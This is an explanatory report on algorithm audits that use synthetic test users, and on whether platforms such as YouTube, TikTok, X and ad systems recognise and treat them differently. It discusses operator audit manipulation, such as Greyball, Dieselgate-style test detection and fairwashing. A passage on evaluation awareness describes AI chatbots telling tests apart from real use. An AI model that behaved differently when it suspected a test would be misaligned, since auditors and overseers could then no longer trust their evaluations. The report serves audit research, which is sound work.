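# Can audited systems tell synthetic test users from real ones, and what follows for audits?

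## What is a synthetic test user, and what goes wrong if a system recognises one?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system from the outside. The auditor sends the system many inputs, records the outputs, and infers from the pattern how the system behaves. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the method, points out that the auditor has no direct access to the system's internals, and that the company behind it may not have consented to the audit or know about it. Most systems that interest auditors decide what people see. Recommender systems pick the posts and videos in a feed, advertising systems pick who gets which advertisement, and AI models such as chatbots write answers to each user's messages.

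Because such systems can adapt their output to each user, an auditor needs a user to test them with, and often invents one. A synthetic test user is an account, browser session or conversation partner that an auditor invents to see how a system treats that kind of user. It might be a TikTok account with a false birth date, a browser that a script has directed through a list of shopping sites, or a series of messages to a chatbot from a fictional patient. Researchers call it a sock puppet when it is a platform account or browser profile, usually controlled by software. If the operator (the company that runs the audited system) or its software can recognise the invented users and treats them differently, the audit measures how the system treats testers instead of how it treats real users.

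The method comes from the social sciences. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers fictitious job applications that matched in education and experience but carried different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and compared the responses. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using this method to audit internet platforms and described five designs in *Auditing Algorithms*, an earlier paper with the same main title.

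### The five types of audit

| Type | What the auditor does | Does it invent users? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program, or a description of it | No |
| User survey | Asks real users what they saw, or asks them to share their searches and results | No |
| Scraping audit | Runs a script that requests pages or search results many times and saves them | Usually not: the script makes no attempt to pass for a person |
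| Sock puppet audit | Runs accounts or browser profiles that imitate people, and records what they receive | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people to use the platform and pass on the results | Sometimes: a recruit may play a part |

The last row covers two arrangements that differ in a way that matters for recognition. Sandvig and colleagues imagined volunteers acting as "secret shoppers", who could explore a sensitive subject by assuming an identity other than their own. The person is real, but the user is partly invented. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British survey of methods for regulators, uses the same name for projects in which people install a browser extension that records what they see in ordinary use. This is a form of data donation, in which real users give auditors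 records of what a platform showed them, without assuming another identity.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also lists a sixth type, the API audit. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another. Access usually requires a key that identifies the holder, so the system's operator can usually tell who the auditor is. The institute warns that the method depends on the API returning the same results as the website. An outsider may have to take that on trust or check it by scraping.

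### Why auditors invent users

Auditors can answer some questions without sock puppets. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), for example, studied *r/popular*, a feed of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit that is open to everyone. A personalised feed has no such public version. Even if operators disclosed their code, reading it would not settle much, because a large system's behaviour depends on the data it processes as well as on its rules.

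The remaining option is to use real users, but a panel that covers every relevant age, income and ethnic group is expensive to recruit, and the auditor can neither see nor reset its members' habits and histories. Using real users also raises privacy problems. *Why do we need to be bots?*, by Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, describes a regional German television station whose Facebook followers complained that they saw only its crime stories. To check whether the feed was leaving out the station's other stories, the researchers could have asked followers to open their accounts. But a Facebook feed mixes a broadcaster's posts with personal messages from friends, and followers could not share one without the other. The researchers instead created their own accounts, which followed only the station. Sandvig and colleagues add that invented users can have attributes that real people may not want to discuss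 with a researcher, such as HIV status or poverty.

Synthetic users appeal to researchers because they make it possible to change one attribute at a time. Two hired testers who differ in race will also differ in voice, manner and much else, whereas two accounts can be the same in every respect but one. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, divided among 14 personas built from US census figures and survey data on political attitudes. A language model used a written description of each persona to choose which posts its accounts liked and which authors they followed. Every persona had 80 accounts. Twenty served as a baseline, and three further groups of twenty each differed from it in one attribute: location (through the internet address), age (through the declared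 birth date) or gender (through the display name). The model had the same instructions for all 80, so a systematic difference between the groups' feeds would suggest that the changed attribute was the cause.

Auditors knowingly trade off realism against control. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested which of YouTube's buttons for refusing videos work. An earlier experiment had given real people a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button, which pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. Those people were using YouTube as they normally would, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge simulated users can't match. But they could also press the button on any subject and then keep watching similar videos, which makes the button's effect harder to measure. Liu and colleagues' simulated users each watched 40 videos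 on one assigned topic and then repeated a single method of getting rid of it.

### The inference from test users to real users

An auditor observes what the test users received and then makes a claim about the public. That claim depends on two assumptions. The first is that a real user with the same profile and click history would have received the same things. The second is that enough of the people the claim is about have similar profiles and histories for the result to describe their experience.

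Morosini and colleagues treat a recommender as an unknown rule that takes two inputs, the signals an account gives off (*s*), such as age or location, and its history on the platform (*h*), and returns a mix of content. We can add a third input, *r*, which equals 1 if the operator or its software has classified the account as a test or a bot and 0 if not, and write the resulting mix as *A*(*s*, *h*, *r*). The first step of the inference is safe if *r* is 0 for all the test users, or if the classification doesn't change the mix, so that *A*(*s*, *h*, 1) = *A*(*s*, *h*, 0). The second step is safe if the test users' *s* and *h* resemble those of the population in question.

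Auditors have mostly relied on *r* being 0. Sandvig and colleagues describe a researcher who feeds false data into the platform, "hoping that the sock puppets cannot be distinguished from actual users". Concealment is part of the method, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) includes sock puppets among the research techniques that may raise problems under American anti-fraud law. However, an audit would still be sound if the operator recognised every test account but did nothing about it.

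The auditor cannot see *r*. Offline audits have the same problem. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) describes an experiment that sent four fictitious résumés to each job opening, and acknowledges that detection by employers cannot be fully ruled out and could not be observed. A rejection looks the same whether the manager is prejudiced or has noticed that the four applicants are suspiciously similar.

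How much an audit relies on the assumption depends on what it claims. An audit that estimates an amount, such as the share of a 13-year-old's feed that concerns self-harm, needs both steps to hold. An audit that estimates a difference, such as whether a change in declared age changes the feed, can tolerate an error that adds the same amount to both groups, because subtracting one result from the other removes it. Morosini and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that any oddities in the language model that runs their accounts cancel out in comparisons within a persona. The reasoning fails if a filter serves every suspected bot the same bland feed, because the filter would remove the difference the auditor was looking for.

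### Recognition, differential treatment and the representativeness gap

"The platform knew they were bots" and "real users don't behave like that" are separate objections to an audit, though people who doubt audits often treat them as the same. A restaurant critic on a working visit illustrates the difference.

Recognition means that the system or its operator correctly classifies a user as a test or a bot. Recognition alone doesn't make an audit inaccurate. If a head waiter recognises a restaurant critic but the kitchen serves her the same lukewarm soup as everyone else, her review will still be accurate.

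Suppose instead that the waiter warns the kitchen, and the critic gets a better cut of meat than a stranger who ordered the same dish. Her review then describes a meal that other guests cannot have. The equivalent in an audit is differential treatment, in which a recognised test user gets a different output from the one a real user in the same position would get.

Suppose instead that nobody recognises her, but she comes alone at six on a Tuesday and orders one of everything. The room is empty and the service is quick, whereas most guests come on Saturday night and wait an hour. Her account of Tuesday is true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of Saturday. An audit has the same problem, called a representativeness gap, when a test user gets different outputs because it behaves unlike real users, even though the system has not recognised it as a test.

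Recognition and a representativeness gap can therefore each occur alone. Differential treatment requires recognition, because an operator cannot single out testers without first distinguishing them from other users, but it does not require a representativeness gap. For example, a sock puppet could copy a real person's behaviour exactly and still be recognised because it connects from a data centre. An auditor may observe differential treatment without finding evidence of the recognition behind it.

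Sock puppets on social media may not represent real users well, whether or not the platform recognises them. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023), in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom, judges the method most useful for the first 10 to 20 interactions after someone joins a platform. After that, a realistic false history becomes very difficult to construct, and the findings become less valid the longer the simulation runs. Scripts also leave out users' own choices. A real viewer who dislikes a run of angry videos may look for something else, while a script programmed to click on the top recommendation will keep doing so.

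Recognition by the operator and unrealistic behaviour need different fixes. An auditor who hides an account from the operator still has to make it behave like a real user, and realistic behaviour is of little use if the operator has a list of the auditor's accounts. The two problems are easy to confuse because either can lead to sock puppets and real users getting different feeds. The auditor cannot tell from that difference alone whether the operator recognised the puppets or the puppets clicked on different things. Unnatural behaviour is also one of the signs that software uses to detect bots, so a single flaw in a script can cause both problems.

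### Who or what does the recognising

The most commonly suspected cause of recognition is the automatic anti-abuse software that platforms run against spam, fake accounts and organised manipulation. A research account that logs in by script and scrolls at regular intervals looks much like the accounts this software is meant to stop. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) observes that measures against malicious bots also hinder legitimate research bots. The software classifies the account as automated and has no separate category for audits. The platform may then lock or ban the account, in which case the auditor loses data but knows it. If the platform instead responded less visibly, such as by ignoring the account's likes when choosing its next videos, the auditor would unknowingly keep collecting misleading data, even if nobody at the company had intended to mislead anyone.

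In other cases, staff deliberately manage what testers see, as with Uber's Greyball program, which showed suspected enforcement officers a false version of the app. Audit manipulation is the narrower term for an operator changing its answers to an auditor's queries so that the system seems to comply. It requires no change to the product that the public uses. A company could keep one model for its customers and a better-behaved one for the auditor, in which case, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) puts it, the audit judges "the interface, not the platform". Theorists of auditing often assume the worst case. For example, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) models a platform that can detect all of the auditor's queries and receives them all before it has to answer any.

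Krafft and colleagues want platforms to let accredited scientists run bots, which would end accidental blocking. But they concede that an operator who authorises the accounts would know which ones they are. That would make deliberate manipulation easier, a danger they compare to the Dieselgate affair, in which cars detected the test stand and ran differently there than on the road.

With AI models, a third possibility is that the audited system itself recognises the test user. A chatbot reads everything the test user writes, and it may infer from an implausibly neat scenario or a stock phrase from a published test that no real person is asking. This is called evaluation awareness, meaning an AI model's ability to tell, or its stated suspicion, that it is in a test and not in real use. It can happen without a filter flagging the conversation or an employee deciding anything. It can also happen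 when the operator may be the party that most wants an honest result, since developers test their own models before release. Auditors have not always anticipated this. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), which presented ChatGPT with fictitious job applicants, listed as an advantage over experiments on human recruiters that the model could be shown similar candidates one after another without concern about detection.

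## Do recommender systems show test accounts something different from what real users see?

Audits of YouTube, TikTok and X have had many accounts banned, but none has found a clear case of a recommender system quietly giving recognised test accounts a different feed. Hardly any of the auditors looked for one, so the lack of a clear case is weak evidence that this doesn't happen. Most compared bots with other bots. Where they compared bots with people, the bots also behaved differently, which is enough to explain a different feed.

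### Bots that click and bots that don't

An auditor can look for different treatment of test accounts without recruiting real users, by running two sets of test accounts that differ only in how obviously automated they are. If the platform treats suspected bots differently, the more obviously automated set should get different recommendations from the other set.

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, mainly wanted to know which shortcuts auditors can take to save money, but two of the shortcuts they tested could also affect whether YouTube recognizes sock puppets. The first is to have an automated browser read the next video's address from the page and load it directly, instead of clicking on the link as a person would. This is easier to program, but common bot-detection tools look for missing clicks, and a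 server might respond by treating the visitor differently. The second is to stay logged out and let YouTube tell the sock puppets apart by their browser cookies, which saves the auditor from buying accounts and verifying phone numbers.

Each sock puppet first watched 32 videos, to give YouTube a history on which to base recommendations, and then a "seed" video. It then followed recommendations for ten steps and recorded the roughly 40 videos recommended at each step. Because watching a video changes later recommendations, a separate, identically trained sock puppet followed each of five paths. Chandio and colleagues combined the five records into a "recommendation tree". They collected four trees for each setting and synchronised them, so that sock puppets that clicked on recommendations and those that loaded the videos directly reached the same position in their trees within seconds of each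 other.

Two identical sock puppets don't get identical recommendations. The test therefore checks whether recommendation trees built by clicking on videos differ from trees built by loading videos directly more than trees built the same way differ from each other. For the average view count of recommended videos, the excess difference was 0.02 million views (95% confidence interval -0.59 to 0.64 million), against averages of around 7 million. The same comparison between logged-in accounts and sock puppets with only cookies gave an excess of 0.05 million views (-0.90 to 0.99 million). Neither test found a significant difference in the variety of channels or the similarity of subject matter.

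Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors don't need to automate clicks, and that a browser with YouTube's cookies "is as good as a YouTube account". But the result is weak evidence about whether YouTube recognizes test accounts, because the sample is small, with four trees a side. With the same number of trees, they did detect a large effect of 2.65 million views from deleting an account's watch history. But the interval for the login test includes effects of nearly a million views in either direction, more than a tenth of the average.

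Both groups were also bots, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Both ran in browsers controlled by automation software, from the same location and in step with each other, so YouTube may have recognised the clickers as bots as easily as the non-clickers. In the notation of the previous section, *r* may have been 1 for both groups. The comparison can reveal differential treatment only if the click, or the login, decides whether YouTube recognises the account as a bot.

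In the same experiments, Chandio and colleagues reduced the share of each training video that the sock puppets watched, in steps from 100% to 10%, and again found no significant change, although Google's publications list watch time among the inputs to YouTube's ranking. The researchers suggest that YouTube may count a video as viewed after 30 seconds or less. A recommender that gave less weight to the behaviour of suspected bots could also produce this result. But YouTube can't have ignored the sock puppets altogether, because the choice of training videos and the choice of seed both changed the recommendations they received.

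### Real people and random bots on TikTok

Comparing bots with real users avoids the problem of comparing bots only with other bots. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2024), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues recruited 347 TikTok users, who requested their own records under European data protection law and donated them. The records covered 9.2 million video views. For *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues compared the first 1,000 videos of each of the 220 donors who had at least 1,000 recommendations with those of five bots. Each bot watched 1,000 videos on TikTok's website between December 2022 and January 2023.

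Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as personalised if it had certain kinds of link to something earlier in the same feed, such as coming from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos or sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end. By this measure, TikTok personalised at least half of the videos it showed to real users and 31% of those it showed to the bots. Some links arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled the real users' videos among their feeds, which gave a baseline of 20%. Real users' feeds were about 30 percentage points above this baseline, and the bots' feeds were 11 points above it.

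The bots' behaviour explains this gap well enough without assuming that TikTok recognises bots and personalises less for them. The bots acted at random. One skipped every video, one watched every video to the end, and one chose between watching and skipping with equal probability. The remaining two also liked videos and followed creators half the time. Such accounts have no tastes for a recommender to discover. Vombatkere and colleagues created this representativeness gap deliberately. They expected less personalisation for the bots and took the lower figure as a sign that their measure worked.

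The measure also widens the gap, because it depends on what the account did as well as what TikTok showed it. Six of the seven conditions for counting a video as personalised require the user to have liked, finished, favourited or followed something. The bot that skipped everything could meet only the seventh, a repeated creator, so it would have scored low even if TikTok had sent it a real person's feed.

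The figure of 31% was also within the human range. Vombatkere and colleagues compared the donors with the least and the most personalised feeds, and found averages of 31% for the lower group and 74% for the upper group. People in the lower group had liked 3% of their videos, and those in the upper group 14%. A person who gives TikTok little information seems to get about as much personalisation, on this measure, as a bot that acts at random.

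*Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, describes sock puppets that each looked for videos on one or two subjects, such as frisbee golf, school or Finnish politics, and watched or liked the ones they found. Their feeds did not contain a clearly larger share of videos on those subjects than the feeds of sock puppets without interests.

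Aarne also tried to repeat the best-known test from a 2021 investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper's bot had watched sad videos twice and others once, and after 224 videos, 93% of what it was shown was about depression. In Aarne's version, the first depression video appeared around 700 videos in, and only two appeared in the whole session.

Aarne thinks the most likely explanation is that TikTok changed its recommender after the newspaper's report. In December 2021, shortly after these tests, TikTok announced that it was trying ways to avoid long runs of similar videos. But the sock puppets also watched for hours at a stretch, shared a few IP addresses and had nearly identical browsers. Aarne acknowledges that TikTok might have taken them all for one user. The account in the repeated test wasn't logged in, because TikTok required an American phone number.

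The test accounts would have received feeds with little personalisation if TikTok had changed its recommender, if their viewing habits were unnatural, or if TikTok had recognised them as bots. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations. If TikTok had ignored the behaviour of suspected bots, the audit would still have produced the reassuring finding that the "rabbit hole" had gone, regardless of what real users were seeing.

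### Replaying real people's viewing histories

Auditors can make bots more representative of real users by having them copy real people's viewing histories. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) chose 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans and assigned four logged-in bots to each history. They deliberately included many histories from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

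All four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the person, in the same order. The control bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three, the "counterfactual" bots, followed YouTube's recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage. If the person's own videos were more partisan than those the counterfactual bots watched, the excess came from the person's preferences rather than YouTube's recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found such an excess, and it was largest for the most partisan viewers. They conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch.

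Copying real histories makes *h* far more realistic than a script would. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that their results therefore describe real users rather than hypothetical ones. But the "real user" in the experiment is a bot replaying a real person's watch history. The panel data include the videos people watched but not the ones YouTube recommended to them, so no one can check whether the bot's sidebar resembled the person's.

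Subtracting one bot's result from another's does not solve this problem here, even though YouTube would presumably recognise all four bots or none. The control bot watched the videos on the person's list regardless of what YouTube recommended, so differential treatment could not affect its score. The counterfactual bots watched what YouTube recommended. If YouTube had recognised all four bots and recommended blander videos than it would have shown a person, the counterfactual bots would have drifted towards moderate videos while the control bot's viewing stayed the same. The difference between them would have grown, and this error would have favoured the study's main conclusion.

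In a second experiment, YouTube evidently tailored its recommendations to what bots had watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots a history of mostly far-right videos and then switched them to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120 videos before the switch rather than 30. YouTube may still have tailored its recommendations less than it would for a person with the same history, but the experiment had no human accounts for comparison.

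### Banned accounts and missing likes

Auditors can sometimes tell that a platform has recognized a test account, because the platform shuts it down. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar and colleagues describe trying to repeat earlier sock puppet audits in January and February 2025. They ran bots in pairs on TikTok's website. One bot in each pair had a distinguishing feature, such as a location in another country or a habit of liking certain videos, and the other served as a control. Each bot was meant to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

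TikTok banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and another 15 after it had finished. That is nearly half of the 42 accounts the design called for, with two in each of 17 scenarios and a fresh pair for each of the four repeated scenarios. Most of the later bans fell on accounts that had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to stop testing there. TikTok also flagged the account with a German location as suspicious, and that account could not complete all its sessions.

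These bans show that TikTok classified the accounts as suspicious, though not necessarily because they behaved like bots. Mosnar and colleagues suspect the cause was their proxy servers, the intermediate computers that made each account appear to be in a particular country. Some of the servers were not in the country the supplier had stated. A real person connecting through one of those servers might also have been banned.

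The 15 later bans are more troubling for an audit than the five earlier ones because the accounts involved lasted until the audit was over. The auditor cannot tell whether TikTok began to suspect these accounts only afterwards or was already treating them differently while they collected data.

Mosnar and colleagues looked for signs of such hidden treatment by requesting the bots' records from TikTok under data protection law. The viewing histories matched the bots' own logs almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. On its own, this would look like a "shadowban", in which a platform lets an account stay active but silently ignores what it does.

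The researchers then checked accounts that were not bots. Likes and follows were also missing from TikTok's records for accounts that had used only the website, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. The most likely cause is therefore the website, not bot detection. The audit still had a problem, because TikTok's recommender may never have received the likes whose effect the researchers were trying to measure. But without the non-bot accounts, they could easily have reported that TikTok was treating bots differently, when the fault affected everyone on the website. The check covered only TikTok's records of what the accounts did, not the videos they were shown.

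### AI-driven accounts on X

Another weakness of scripted bots is that their behaviour usually changes along with their supposed identity. Morosini and colleagues address this in their experiment on X. A conventional auditor comparing a young user with an old one might write two scripts with different tastes. If the feeds then differ, X may have responded to the age or to the tastes.

Morosini and colleagues separate the two by giving every account with the same persona one rule of behaviour, *π*: the persona's written description, which OpenAI's model GPT-4o applied to each post. Only the profile varies. Let *s*₀ be the original profile, *s*₁ the profile with one attribute changed, and *Y* some property of the resulting feed, such as the share of toxic posts. The quantity of interest is

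Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*],

where E is the average over accounts. An account with a changed birth date, for example, went on acting as a person of the original age. The accounts' histories could still diverge, because X might show them different posts to react to. But that divergence would itself be a consequence of the changed birth date, and so part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

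This arrangement controls *π* and *s* but not *r*. The subtraction would cancel a uniform error, but if X responded less to the profiles of accounts it suspected were synthetic, Δ would shrink towards zero. The average effects that Morosini and colleagues report are indeed close to zero. Only two of the 18 were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

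Other results from the same accounts make it unlikely that X was serving suspected bots a standard feed. When the researchers let the effect differ between personas, they rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six properties they measured. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithmic feed increased the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. X was therefore personalising these feeds to some degree, but the data don't show whether a human account would have got more or less personalisation.

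Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but used only 826, because the rest failed X's verification at sign-up, according to an appendix. Those 826 still produced more than 200,000 views of posts. The researchers argue that the losses can't bias their comparisons, because accounts with the same persona and profile are interchangeable. But the losses were somewhat uneven. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 with the original profile passed verification, compared with 191 with a changed location. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, X's checks were responding to location, one of the attributes under test, and the accounts left in the study were those that looked less suspicious to X.

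The researchers expected X to suspend any test accounts it detected after sign-up. They took steps to make the accounts look human and wrote software to recover accounts that X had temporarily locked. They don't report how many accounts X locked or suspended, but they do report that accounts lasted 13 days on average in a 24-day experiment, partly because the researchers had deliberately created them at different times. The average was similar for all four profile conditions, which is good evidence that suspensions did not distort the comparison between, say, older and younger profiles. It cannot show whether X treated the remaining test accounts the same as real users' accounts.

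Morosini and colleagues did not compare the feeds with those of real users, and the accounts behaved oddly in places. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, and together followed 13 authors in about 243,000 decisions. The researchers argue that the accounts' behaviour only has to stay the same across profiles and be realistic enough to trigger personalisation, not imitate a person faithfully. That is a reasonable defence of the findings on changing a birth date, but a weaker one for the findings likely to attract the most attention, such as a 39% increase in toxic posts in the algorithmic feed. The researchers concede that how the model tends to behave may have influenced the size of those figures.

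### The comparison nobody has run

These studies show that platforms recognise and remove some test accounts, and that recommenders respond to the behaviour of many others. None of the studies compared what a platform recommended to a human and to an automated account with the same history, so they don't show whether test accounts get the same response as a person would.

On YouTube, such an experiment looks feasible. A person would use a new account for a few days, with a browser extension recording every recommendation. A bot with its own new account would replay the person's viewing at the same times of day and over the same kind of connection. Because a bot can open any video by its address, the two viewing histories would stay identical even if the recommendations began to differ. Hosseinmardi and colleagues have already built most of the bot's part of this experiment, but they had no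 record of the recommendations shown to human users.

This is harder to test on TikTok, because the platform chooses every video in the main feed and the two accounts would start to see different ones almost at once. The auditor could instead have people imitate the bot by following its rule by hand, for example by watching every cooking video twice and skipping the rest. The people would behave unnaturally, but in the same way as the bots, so a consistent difference between the feeds would be hard to attribute to behaviour.

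Either version would need many pairs of accounts. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two bots with identical settings at the same time, the average similarity between their feeds, measured by shared hashtags, was only 10%. A human and a bot would therefore get very different videos even from a platform that treated them alike. To account for this, the auditor could use the comparison that Chandio and colleagues used for their trees, and test whether human-bot pairs differ by more than human-human and bot-bot pairs do.

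A clear difference would be evidence that the platform treats test accounts differently, but it would not show how. The platform might use a bot score in its ranking, or discard a suspected bot's likes before ranking starts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) makes the general point that audits which infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs give limited insight into how it works. Reading the code could help, but only part of the codebase was available for that audit.

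## Do websites and advertising systems serve test users differently?

Some websites block automated visitors or don't run some of the scripts for them that they run for people. There is much less evidence about advertising. None of the audits described here found an advertising system recognising an auditor's invented profile and choosing different ads for it, but only one compared its profiles' ads with those of real users. Systems also often fail to recognise automated visitors, and advertisers have paid for years to show ads to software that openly identifies itself as a bot.

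### How an ad reaches a page

Suppose someone who has been reading about running shoes opens a news site. Sites differ in the details, but the ad this person sees is typically the result of six steps:

1. The site's server receives the request and sends the page. If the server suspects a bot, it may send an error message or a puzzle instead.
2. The page loads scripts from advertising and tracking companies. The scripts look for cookies, small identifying files that the companies stored in the browser on earlier visits, and use them to find the visitor's profile. The profile might include an age group and an interest in jogging.
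3. The site offers its ad space for sale. One advertiser may already have bought some of the space under a contract, whoever the visitor turns out to be. The rest goes to ad networks, which represent many advertisers, or to an auction.
4. Potential buyers receive some information about the visitor. Some advertisers pay for a "pre-bid" filter, which is supposed to stop them from bidding for a bot's attention.
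5. The remaining buyers bid, usually offering more for a visitor they know something about. The highest bidder's ad appears on the page.
6. A verification company may then check again whether the visitor was a bot, in which case the advertiser may get its money back.

A website or advertising system can treat a synthetic profile differently from a real user at any of the first five steps. The sixth step affects only billing, because the visitor has already seen the ad.

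Advertisers have a stronger motive to filter out bots than the operators of the recommender systems in the previous section, because they usually pay for each view. The sites and intermediaries that sell the space earn money from the same views, so they have less incentive to filter. Each company in the chain may also classify the visitor separately. In the notation used earlier, each company has its own *r*, and one bidder may accept a profile as a person while another classifies it as a bot.

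Site servers seem to send much the same page whatever name a browser gives. Intumwayase, Fouad and colleagues (2023), in *UA-RADAR*, loaded 270,048 pages with ordinary browsers and with browsers that gave their name as "None". The pages were the same before any scripts ran, but 8.4% differed afterwards, partly because of scripts for advertising and bot detection. All the browsers were automated, so the test shows the effect of hiding a browser's identity, not the effect of being a bot. But it suggests that auditors should look for different treatment in the scripts as well as in the page the server sends.

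### Audits with invented profiles

Early audits of online advertising tested whether companies used people's browsing to choose ads. To do this, the auditors had to make a new browser look to the advertising system as if it belonged to someone with particular interests.

For *Adscape*, Barford, Canadi and colleagues (2014) created 340 such profiles, each for a different interest category that Google offered to advertisers. For each profile, a program opened an empty Firefox browser and visited 50 popular websites on that subject. The researchers then used the profiles to collect ads from 180 websites over two days in October 2013. They recorded about 875,000 ad views and 175,000 distinct ads.

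Barford and colleagues checked their profiles on the page where Google lists the interests it has assigned to a user. Google had assigned interests to most of the profiles, but many of those interests were irrelevant to the profile's intended subject. Profiles built around health often had no relevant interests.

They also considered the possibility that an ad system would classify a browser as a bot if it visited the same page too often. In a trial, they made 100 visits with each of 100 combinations of profile and website. They looked for two signs of recognition, the ads stopping or public service announcements replacing them, and saw neither.

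That rules out a crude response but not a subtle one. If some advertisers had bid less for these browsers, or stopped bidding, other advertisers' ads would have filled the space and the test would have shown nothing unusual. The mix of advertisers did change over the 100 visits in the main study. Profiles with interests began to receive ads from companies with more popular websites, while profiles with no browsing history, which made as many visits, showed no such change. Frequent visits alone therefore don't explain the shift. If the ad systems had gradually classified all the browsers as bots, the profiles with no history might have shown it too.

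On half of the websites that Barford and colleagues analysed for targeting, at least 80% of the ads went to some profiles significantly more often than to others. Advertisers were evidently using the profiles' invented histories. But the researchers had no ads from real users for comparison, so they could not tell whether real users with similar histories would have received the same ads.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, designed an audit that depended less on convincing profiles. Their program, AdFisher, started a set of identical browsers and randomly assigned half to a treatment, such as visiting websites about substance abuse. It then collected ads from the same news site in every browser. They used a machine-learning model to predict from the ads which group each browser belonged to, and a statistical test to check whether the predictions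 were better than chance.

The browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites received ads for a rehabilitation centre, but Google's page of assigned interests did not change. This also casts doubt on the first check in *Adscape*. If the page leaves out sensitive interests that affect ads, an empty list doesn't show that advertisers ignored the profile.

The best-known result came from an experiment in which Datta and colleagues set the gender on Google's settings page to male for one group of simulated users and female for another, then had both groups visit job sites. The simulated men received more ads from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The difference was significant in May, but three versions of the experiment run in July were inconclusive.

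The agency might have changed its campaign, or Google might have begun to recognise AdFisher's browsers. The second explanation looks less likely because the substance abuse experiment worked in May and in all three July versions, so the ad system was still responding to the browsers' histories. It could have treated gender differently, though.

All of AdFisher's browsers ran on one machine with one IP address, which kept the groups comparable but made them easy to recognise as a set. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that Google might detect the experiment and stop using the information under test, in which case they would miss a real effect. They also consider the reverse, that Google might use the information only when it detects an experiment, but think it would be odd for a company to misbehave only towards people trying to catch it. By this reasoning, detection is a less likely explanation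 for a finding of misconduct than for a finding of none.

This reasoning needs care when an auditor treats the absence of a difference as evidence of misconduct. In *Opted Out, Yet Tracked*, Liu, Iqbal and Saxena (2022) tested whether advertisers respect a user's refusal to have personal data processed or sold. They created profiles for 16 interests, plus an empty one as a control, and measured how much advertisers bid to reach each one. Some websites run the ad auction in the visitor's browser (client-side header bidding), so a program can read the bids as they arrive.

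If advertisers respect an opt-out, they should bid no more for a user whose interests they know than for one they know nothing about. On websites that used Cookiebot, a tool for recording visitors' consent, profiles that had opted out under European rules still drew average bids 6% to 15% higher than the control. Bids did not differ significantly between opting out and opting in for any of the 16 interests. Liu, Iqbal and Saxena conclude that in many cases advertisers keep using the data after users opt out.

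To make the profiles look human, the researchers added mouse movements, scrolling and random pauses, and turned on their software's protections against bot detection. But the browsers ran on Amazon's cloud servers, which could have given them away. An advertiser that suspected a bot might have ignored the profile whether or not the profile had opted out. Bids for the two groups would then have looked alike even if the advertiser didn't honor opt-outs.

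The higher bids for profiles with interests count against this explanation, although the gap was small and the significance tests compared opting out to opting in, not profiles with interests to the control. Tracking companies were also apparently willing to track a browser in a data centre. On the Cookiebot sites in the European test, they shared cookies with each other an average of 27 times per profile after it opted in, and once after it opted out.

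Reading bids also shows the auditor only the companies that bid, a limitation that no disguise would remove entirely. An advertiser whose filter rejected the browser places no bid, so the data overrepresent advertisers that either failed to recognise the profile as synthetic or bid anyway.

### A comparison with real users' ads

*Talon* (Solomos, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2018) compared invented profiles with real users in a study of cross-device tracking, in which advertisers work out that a phone and a computer belong to the same person. To make the profiles realistic, the researchers took interests and habits from browsing data that an earlier study had collected from 126 people, most of whom had supplied records from both kinds of device.

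The experiment used a phone and two desktop computers. The phone shared an internet connection with one of the computers, as it would in a home, while the other computer connected from elsewhere. The phone visited websites on a subject such as travel. Both computers then visited the same neutral pages, such as weather sites, and recorded the ads. If the computer that shared the phone's connection received more travel ads than the other computer, advertisers had probably linked it to the phone.

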